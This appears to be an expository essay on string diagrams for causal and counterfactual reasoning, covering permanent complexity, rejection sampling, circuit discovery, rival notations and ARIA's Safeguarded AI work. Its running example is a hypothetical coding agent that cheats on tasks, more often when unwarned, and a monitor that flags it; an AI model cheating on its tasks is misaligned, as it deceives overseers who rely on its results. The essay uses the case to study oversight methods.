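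The permanent is the total weight of a small diagram. For each row of the matrix, draw a box that outputs a column number, with the entries of the row as weights. For each pair of rows, add a box that takes both column numbers and gives weight 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. With two rows, the diagram is

```
  [  differ  ]
   |        |
[row 1]  [row 2]
```

With more rows, copy dots supply each column number to all the *differ* boxes that need it. A 30 × 30 matrix takes 30 row boxes and 435 *differ* boxes, although its permanent is a sum of 30!, or about 2.7 × 10<sup>32</sup>, products. If each of 30 AI agents picks one of 30 servers at random, with its own probability for each server, the diagram represents the probability that no two agents pick the same server, which is the permanent of the matrix of their probabilities.

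An *arithmetic circuit* is a fixed list of additions and multiplications. Any method that sums over wires in an order chosen in advance is such a circuit, with the entries of the boxes as its inputs. VP ≠ VNP, a statement open since the late 1970s, implies that circuits for the permanent need a number of operations that grows faster than every polynomial in the size of the matrix. Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of this statement in November 2026, which Scott Aaronson discusses in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Given VP ≠ VNP, no family of polynomial-size circuits can compute the weights of all diagrams, because the diagram for a permanent has only polynomially many boxes with small tables. Adding division, which normalisation boxes need, would not help, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 how to remove divisions from such circuits with little increase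 in size.

The theorem leaves several ways around this limit:

- *Fixed numbers.* A circuit has to work for all possible entries, but a program can look at the numbers first. If all the entries are 1, for example, the permanent of an n × n matrix is simply n!. The theorem does not exclude a fast program of this kind for every table of ordinary numbers.
- *Approximation.* Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a randomised algorithm that approximates the permanent of any non-negative matrix in polynomial time. This doesn't extend to all diagrams, since Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard in general.
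- *Special structure.* Diagrams with small treewidth remain easy. Structure can help elsewhere too. The 30 × 30 permanent has treewidth 29, so summing over its wires one at a time would require tables with up to 30<sup>30</sup> entries. A formula by Herbert Ryser takes about 30 × 2<sup>30</sup>, or 32 billion, steps, which an ordinary computer can manage.

### Sampling when the facts are rare

Sampling avoids the sum over wires. In *rejection sampling*, we run the model repeatedly, throw away every run that doesn't match the known facts, and record the outcomes of the rest. Ackerman and colleagues include a proof that the recorded outcomes follow the conditional distribution exactly. If the facts have probability p, each match takes 1/p runs on average:

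| Known fact | Probability | Runs per match |
|---|---|---|
| An unwarned run cheated | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| The alarm sounded | 0.0585 | 17 |
| A one-in-a-million failure occurred | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 1 million |
| The agent wrote one exact text of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 1/2 | 10<sup>−301</sup> | 10<sup>301</sup> |

Estimating a probability near 50% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 9,600 matches. Getting that many matches for the one-in-a-million failure takes about 9.6 billion runs.

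If the score is continuous, a simulated score would never exactly match the observed one. If the densities are known, the sampler can instead keep each run with a probability proportional to the density of the observed score for that kind of run. For the suspicion score of 0.73, the density was 2 for bad runs and 0.1 for good ones, so the sampler keeps every bad run and 5% of the good ones. If 1% of runs are bad, it keeps 5.95% of all runs, and 16.8% of those are bad, which matches Bayes' formula.

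Overseers can often avoid waiting for a match by starting from a saved state, as in the AISI replays, or by recovering Gumbel noise that fits a language model's text. Neither method helps with a rare fact that depends on something nobody recorded, such as the state of an outside server. Then the simulator has to produce the fact by chance, or someone has to design a sampler for that model.

### Known inputs and unknown circuits

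Neural networks are far larger than any of the diagrams discussed so far. The open model Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and passes 4,096 numbers per token from each layer to the next, for a total of 131,072 activations per token. Exact inference over so many continuous variables is infeasible.

Many interpretability experiments don't require summing over possible values, because the input is known and every activation therefore has a single value. An interchange intervention takes one run of the network on the source input and one on the base input, however many activations there are. Computation on the same network becomes intractable when a researcher reasons from activations back to inputs, for instance by asking which of all possible inputs would produce a certain level of "suspicion".

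Searching for the right part of a network also takes a lot of computation. A network with 1,000 components has 2<sup>1000</sup> possible circuits. Testing one circuit on one input is quick, but a researcher usually wants the smallest circuit that reproduces some behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analyse many versions of this search for simple layered networks and find that most are intractable in the worst case. Many stay intractable even when certain features of the network or the circuit, such as its size, are small, or when an approximate answer is enough. Requiring a circuit to work for every input makes the search harder, because testing even one candidate may then involve checking all the inputs.

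Some searches with weaker requirements are fast. Suppose we want a working circuit with at least one component whose removal would break it. We can list the 1,000 components in any order and consider removing them one by one. The full network works and the empty one doesn't, so at least one removal must turn a working circuit into a broken one. We can find such a step in about ten tests by testing the halfway point and then repeatedly halving the remaining range. The circuit just before that step works and needs the component removed next, though it may be much larger than necessary.

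These are worst-case results, and trained networks may be easier. Still, a search method that works on small examples is not guaranteed to work on large ones, and a researcher who reports a small circuit generally cannot show that no smaller one exists.

### Calculations on paper and in software

Published calculations with normalisation boxes are small. Jacobs and colleagues work through part of a standard medical network for diagnosing newborn children. Their diagram has nine variables with 23,328 combinations of values, which a laptop can list in a moment. They derive a channel that gives the level of oxygen in the lower body from two other observations, and check its six rows with six queries in pgmpy, a Python library for inference. Readers can see more easily from the channel than from separate queries that one of the two observations barely matters. But the channel's table doubles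 in size with each additional two-valued observation, and with 20 of them it would have over a million rows.

Redrawing a diagram can still save a lot of computation. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of Alice and Bob, who want to meet at one of two places but cannot communicate. Each chooses by simulating the other, who in turn simulates the first, down to a fixed depth. In the diagram, every simulation is a normalisation box inside another one. The rules for nested boxes reduce them all to a single box, and Bob's probability of choosing a place is proportional to p<sup>2n+1</sup>, where p is the place's popularity and n is the depth.

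Suppose 60% of people prefer the first place. At depth 5, the formula gives a probability of 0.6<sup>11</sup> / (0.6<sup>11</sup> + 0.4<sup>11</sup>), or 98.9%, that Bob goes there. A program that used rejection sampling at every level would need about 860 random draws to simulate one of Bob's decisions. Probabilistic programs and string diagrams are often interchangeable, so a compiler could use the same rules to speed up such programs.

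The Python library DisCoPy can build and evaluate string diagrams, and PyZX automatically simplifies a related kind of diagram for quantum circuits. Inference programs, however, usually need the joint density of all the random choices, including the inner ones. Ordinary channels don't keep this density, because joining two channels sums out the variable on the wire between them. Sennesh and van de Meent (2023), in *String Diagrams with Factorized Densities*, define a category whose maps retain the density as a product of factors, and describe it as a step towards connecting the theory with practice.

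The removal rule for normalisation boxes can be hard to automate. It requires checking that every possible value of the evidence has positive probability, which in a large diagram can be as hard as solving a constraint puzzle. Giving every output of every box at least a tiny probability would guarantee this condition, but it would also make the deterministic boxes slightly random, and counterfactual diagrams need those boxes to be deterministic.

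## What string diagrams add to other causal notations

Researchers could write exact counterfactual questions before they used string diagrams to do it. At least four other notations can express the question about the run that cheated, but they differ in how they treat the missing coupling between the two worlds.

### Equations and potential outcomes

*Structural equations* are the usual way to write a functional causal model. The coding agent needs two of them, W = coin and C = f(W, U), and the question becomes

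P(f(warned, U) = cheats | W = unwarned, f(W, U) = cheats)

The same U appears before and after the bar, so the two worlds share their background. Anyone who knows f and the distribution of U can compute the answer, but it is harder to see which changes to f would alter that answer. Numbering the ten hidden values in the opposite order produces a function that looks different but gives the same answers. Replacing model A's function with model B's keeps all the rates the same but lowers the answer from 5/6 to 1/6. De Lara therefore cautions against picking a convenient function "without loss of generality", as some papers do.

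The *potential outcomes* framework, common in medicine and the social sciences, gives every run two outcomes, C<sub>warned</sub> and C<sub>unwarned</sub>. The log shows only the one for the instruction the run received. The question is now

P(C<sub>warned</sub> = cheats | W = unwarned, C<sub>unwarned</sub> = cheats)

Because a coin toss determined the warning, this equals the probability that both outcomes are "cheats", divided by 0.6. The notation makes it obvious that the engineer lacks a joint probability for two variables that nobody ever observes together. It shows less about mechanisms. The formula would look the same if a hidden factor influenced both warnings and cheating, so the analyst has to state separately that the coin toss is independent of the two outcomes.

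Park, Yang and Icard (2026) raise further objections to the potential outcomes framework in *Counterfactual spaces*. It adds a variable for each intervention under consideration, but has no built-in way to carry out one intervention after another. It also leaves out counterfactuals in which nobody intervenes.

### A program that runs both worlds

A probabilistic program can express the same question in a few lines:

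```
repeat
    u  = random whole number from 1 to 10
    w  = "warned" or "unwarned", by coin toss
    c  = f(w, u)
    c* = f("warned", u)
until w = "unwarned" and c = "cheats"
output c*
```

The program draws u once and uses it twice. Its loop rejects every run that does not match the facts, which has the same effect as the caps and the normalisation box. With model A's function, the program outputs "cheats" five times out of six.

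An engineer can run this program, which is a considerable advantage over a diagram. But suppose a colleague tidies the code by moving the random draw inside the function, so that the two calls become f(w) and f("warned"). Each call now draws its own number, and the answer falls to 50%. Tests of the cheating rates would not reveal the mistake, because the rates are still 60% and 50%. In a string diagram, the change would be visible because the forked wire from u would be gone. The program also imposes an order on its lines that is partly arbitrary. Tossing the coin before drawing u changes the program's text but not the diagram.

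### Counterfactual spaces

Park and colleagues start from the joint distribution. A *counterfactual probability space* is an ordinary probability space in which every outcome is a pair, with one member for the actual world and one for the other world. This definition requires no functions, background variables or interventions. The two worlds may be independent, determine each other completely, or fall anywhere in between.

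Suppose every run of the coding agent in the second world carries a warning. The table below gives two possible spaces. The first comes from model A. In the second, the two worlds share only the task's difficulty, and everything else about the run is redrawn.

| Actual world | Model A: cheats in second world | Model A: honest in second world | Shared difficulty: cheats in second world | Shared difficulty: honest in second world |
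|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwarned, cheats | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.195 | 0.105 |
| Unwarned, honest | 0 | 0.20 | 0.055 | 0.145 |
| Warned, cheats | 0.25 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Warned, honest | 0 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

The answer, from the first row, is 0.25 / 0.30 = 5/6 (about 83%) for model A and 0.195 / 0.30 = 65% with shared difficulty.

The last two rows show a choice that a parallel worlds model does not allow. If the actual run already had a warning, such a model makes the second world identical to the first, so a run that cheated would certainly cheat again. If the two worlds share only the difficulty, it cheats again with probability 0.17 / 0.25 = 68%. Park and colleagues regard this range of choices as a strength, and object that functional models by definition make the worlds as similar as possible.

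They also treat counterfactuals and interventions as independent ideas that can be combined, rather than placing counterfactuals a level above interventions, as is usual. A *counterfactual causal space* adds a table for every set of variables that someone might fix in either world. An axiom ensures that fixing a variable in one world never changes the probabilities within the other. In an invented example, a student skips a revision class and fails the exam, and the query is how likely the student is to pass in the second world.

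| In the second world | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| The student decides freely whether to attend | 18% |
| The student happens to attend | 20% |
| Someone makes the student attend | 24% |

The three questions sound alike in English. A structural causal model usually answers only the last kind, and the backtracking version answers the second.

The theory allows cycles, so it could describe mutual influence between an agent and an overseer without unrolling the loop in time. It also covers processes in continuous time. Park and colleagues show how to build a counterfactual space from any structural causal model and from potential outcomes.

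The drawback of this generality is that the tables do not show why the worlds' results are related. In another of their examples, an astronomer looks for a star through a telescope that may be faulty. On clear nights the result is the same in both worlds because they share the telescope, but the telescope is not in the table. An overseer who saw only the joint probabilities for the coding agent could not tell whether the worlds shared the task, the sampler or something else. Each set of variables to fix also needs its own table, so two variables in each world require 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 tables, and ten require 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million. A functional model generates all these tables from one function per variable.

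### Canonical representations

De Lara's *canonical representations* keep the causal graph but replace each function and its background variable with a coupling. For each variable, the coupling is a joint distribution over the values the variable would take under every possible setting of its direct causes. The known rates fix the distribution under each setting, so the analyst chooses only how those distributions are linked.

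Cheating has one direct cause with two settings, so its canonical representation is the table of four response types. A string diagram can hold the same information:

```
     C                C*
     |                |
 [choose]         [choose]
  |    |           |    |
[coin] |       [warned] |
       |                |
       +-------o--------+
               |
            [types]
```

Here *types* outputs one of the four response types, and *choose* looks up what a run of that type does under the given instruction. The *choose* box is the same in every model, so models A and B differ only in *types*. Lorenz and Tull's definition already allows this choice of background variable. A diagram can therefore show the coupling as explicitly as a table does, but only if its author draws it this way.

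De Lara proves that two structural causal models agree on every counterfactual exactly when they have the same canonical representation. The two numberings of the hidden values therefore count as one model, while models A and B remain distinct. The graph still limits which counterfactuals are possible. For instance, if the agent behaves the same way in both worlds, the monitor must react the same way too, because its response to each kind of conduct is part of the background that both worlds share. In a counterfactual space, the monitor could sound in one world and stay silent in the other.

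A further step, called *normalisation*, which is unrelated to the normalisation box, separates the choice of coupling from the rates. It borrows from the theory of copulas, which statisticians use to describe dependence between variables apart from their individual distributions. Give each run one hidden score for each instruction, both following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent cheats without a warning if the first score is below 0.253, which happens 60% of the time, and with a warning if the second is below 0, which happens 50% of the time. The correlation between the scores is then a dial the analyst can turn:

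| Correlation | Chance that the run would still have cheated |
|---|---|
| 1 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 63% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −1 | 17% |

Changing the counterfactuals in a canonical representation never changes the rates, whereas someone who adjusts f in the structural equations to change a counterfactual can easily change the rates by accident. De Lara does not claim that canonical representations are better for every purpose. They require an acyclic graph with no hidden common causes, but Lorenz and Tull's diagrams can include such causes. Canonical representations also don't determine which counterfactual assumptions the analyst should choose.

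### What the claim for diagrams rests on

Lorenz and Tull conclude that causal reasoning is "most naturally and intuitively done as diagrammatic reasoning". Their reasons are that a diagram contains everything a causal model contains, that the rules for redrawing it cover what people normally do with such a model, and that people who work this way see more clearly.

The evidence for the first premise is the exact correspondence between causal models and interpreted diagrams, which Jacobs and colleagues had already proved for Bayesian networks in 2018. In the conventional framework, a graph and a probability distribution are separate objects, and a researcher has to track how each constrains the other, whereas a diagram combines them. The second premise holds for conditioning, interventions and counterfactuals as Lorenz and Tull define them, but not for cycles or nested queries.

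A sceptic can also use these successes to argue that diagrams may only restate what was already known. If the correspondence is exact, translating a well-posed question into a diagram cannot change its answer. The reply has to rely on the third premise, which would have support if diagrams helped people distinguish questions they had confused, find an error, prove something new, or develop a new algorithm or experiment.

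### Separating questions

Diagrams separate some questions that are easy to confuse. The diagram for "Would this run still have cheated?" has caps in the actual world, which the diagram for "What would a warning do?" lacks. Lorenz and Tull also use diagrams to distinguish the two ways of updating on uncertain evidence, a distinction they call underappreciated.

Other notations can make these distinctions too. In potential outcomes, the fact about the actual run appears after the conditioning bar. Philosophers and statisticians had described both rules for uncertain evidence without string diagrams. Lorenz and Tull's definition cannot represent the student who happens to attend the class, because it creates alternative worlds only by intervention. The table of a counterfactual space is clearer for that question.

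### Finding errors

The best evidence that diagrams expose errors involves events of probability zero. Lorenz and Tull re-examine a result by Shpitser and Pearl about a graph in which X influences Z, Z influences Y, and a hidden cause influences both X and Z. This graph describes the coding agent when nobody records task difficulty. X is the warning, Z is cheating, and Y is the monitor's flag.

Suppose we ask how often the monitor would flag cheating runs if the operator warned every run. The published answer is the flag rate among cheating runs in the log. Here that is 80%, since the monitor responds only to conduct. Now suppose that half the runs in the log carried a warning, and that the agent cheated in 60% of the unwarned runs and none of the others. Two models fit:

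- Warnings always prevent cheating. If the operator warned every run, there would be no cheating runs to flag, and the question would have no answer.
- Warnings do nothing, but the operator warned exactly the runs on easy tasks, where the agent never cheats. If the operator warned every run, the agent would still cheat on 60% of hard tasks, and the monitor would flag 80% of those runs.

These models cannot be distinguished using the log, so the answer is strictly not identifiable. In the diagram, the problem appears as a leftover weight inside the normalisation box. We may drop the weight if it is positive, but that depends on the hidden cause. According to Lorenz and Tull, the earlier paper appears to have glossed over this condition. They find a similar omission in a result by Correa and colleagues about more general interventions. For that result, the diagram yields the published formula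 with extra conditions, and one case remains undecided.

These corrections are valid but small. If warned runs in the log cheat with any positive probability, they will also cheat with positive probability after the intervention, and the difficulty disappears. A careful reader could also have found the difficulty without a diagram, because the weight is the denominator in the ordinary formula for conditional probability.

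String diagrams also force a choice that causal graphs can leave open. Causal graphs often use a two-headed arrow to mean that two variables may share a hidden cause. If three variables are linked in pairs, there might be one cause behind all three or a separate cause for each pair. A string diagram has to show hidden causes as boxes, so its author must choose. The choice makes no difference to the effects of interventions, though researchers relied on this for years before Richardson and colleagues proved it. Whether it matters for counterfactuals seems to be unsettled. Lorenz and Tull know of no proof that it doesn't, and they use the more cautious drawing.

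Lorenz and Tull's correction of Englberger and Dhami is weaker evidence about the value of the notation, because the false statement was itself about string diagrams.

### New theorems

The strongest case for the categorical approach is that one proof can cover several kinds of probability that would each need a separate proof with conventional methods. Fritz and Klingler's test for independence is an example.

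The same applies to some results on identification. Lorenz and Tull distinguish three things that can happen when someone tries to rewrite a query in terms of the data:

1. The rewriting succeeds using only the general rules. The formula then holds in every setting that supports the rules, whatever the numbers are.
2. It succeeds only under a condition on the numbers, such as a weight being positive.
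3. It fails. This alone does not show that the query is unidentifiable, because someone still has to construct two models that fit the data and disagree.

Positive results therefore carry over to new settings much more easily than negative ones. A proof of non-identifiability needs a pair of differing models, and a setting with few channels might not contain such a pair.

Some results also concern ideas that were first formulated in string diagrams, such as Lorenz and Tull's conditions for mechanism-level abstraction. It is fair to count these theorems as new, but an overseer whose data are all finite tables gains nothing from a proof that also holds beyond the finite case.

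### New algorithms

String diagrams add less to the algorithms. Both *simplify-cf* and *id-cf* translate existing procedures. They give the same formula for the three-world medical query that Shpitser and Pearl found, with added conditions for when the facts are impossible. Lorenz and Tull acknowledge that the completeness arguments, which they borrow, are not really diagrammatic.

What is new is the simplicity of the soundness proof. A student could follow the three-world example without first learning any theorems about counterfactuals.

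The removal rule that Jacobs and colleagues added in 2025 is more plausibly a new method, because it yields a whole channel instead of a single answer. Lorenz and Tull likewise define a counterfactual as a whole distribution. If the model rules out the known facts, the result is zero for every outcome, whereas the conventional expression for a single probability is undefined. But standard software can produce the same channel row by row. The published examples mostly reproduce values or formulas that were already available, so they show that the calculation is correct but not that it was needed.

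### New experiments

Lorenz and Tull, like Jacobs and colleagues, demonstrate their methods on worked examples and do not run experiments, but a diagram can suggest one. The coding agent's worlds can be drawn with a shared wire for the task and separate boxes for all other randomness. The shared wire represents something the operator can save and reuse, so the operator can run every task twice, once with a warning and once without, and count the pairs in which the agent cheats both times.

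If difficulty is the only relevant feature of a task, this should happen in 39% of pairs, which gives the 65% answer from the second space in the table. No experiment could check model A's 5/6 in this way, because it depends on background that nobody can save. A share well above 39% would mean that tasks differ in some other way that affects cheating, so difficulty alone was not the right thing to record.

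The diagram is one way to reach this design, but medical researchers use the same idea in crossover trials, which give each patient two treatments in turn. Diagrams would pass this test on their own merits only if someone could point to an experiment that researchers had overlooked until they drew the model.

### The value of a better notation

Perhaps these tests ask too much. Arithmetic is much easier in decimal digits than in Roman numerals, and nobody expects a good notation for numbers to lead to new numbers. Lorenz and Tull make a similar argument. They give three reasons to care about elegance even though algorithms already solve many causal problems. The right language has helped science to progress in the past. Practitioners sometimes need to work through a case with pen and paper. And if causal reasoning is to become part of general scientific education, perhaps even at school,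 students need the easiest language available.

This argument is reasonable, but its central claim is about readers, and Lorenz and Tull do not compare how well people reason in different notations. They support the claim with examples that they find easy, and compare their hopes with a recent effort to teach quantum physics through diagrams. They concede that diagrams may take up more space than a conventional treatment. An overseer who already knows potential outcomes would also have to learn to read caps and normalisation boxes.

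The notations would not be hard to compare. Researchers could give engineers the same incident as equations, a program or a diagram, and ask them to find the shared randomness or say which facts the answer depends on. The program whose random draw has moved inside the function would make a good test case. A higher success rate with diagrams would directly support the third premise, even if diagrams never led to a new theorem.

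### Use in AI safety work

String diagrams are already used in the quantum computing industry, where the *ZX-calculus*, a set of rules for redrawing circuits, is widespread. In AI safety, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has supported work on them. Its Safeguarded AI programme aims for AI-designed controllers that come with *proof certificates*, which a computer can quickly check to confirm that the controller meets its specification within a mathematical model of the world.

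Such a programme needs a precise language for the model. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI TA1.1 Theory Call for proposals* (2024) asked researchers to develop one. The plan was for one lead author to deliver a single, dissertation-length definition of the programme's languages in a second phase, and for other organisations to turn it into robust software.

Fabio Zanasi at University College London, who had co-written the 2018 paper on diagram surgery, led one of the funded projects. It aimed to find complete sets of axioms for string diagrams of probabilistic processes, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list of teams. A set of axioms is complete if its rules are enough to redraw any diagram as any other that describes the same process. Another team, led by Ohad Kammar at the University of Edinburgh, planned a language for random processes based on *quasi-Borel spaces*, a setting designed for programs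 that treat functions as random values.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* project list marks both projects as closed. Their stated aims were to build languages in which others could describe and verify systems, not to answer an oversight question about a particular AI agent. Even complete success would therefore not show that the diagrams help with a case like the cheating run.
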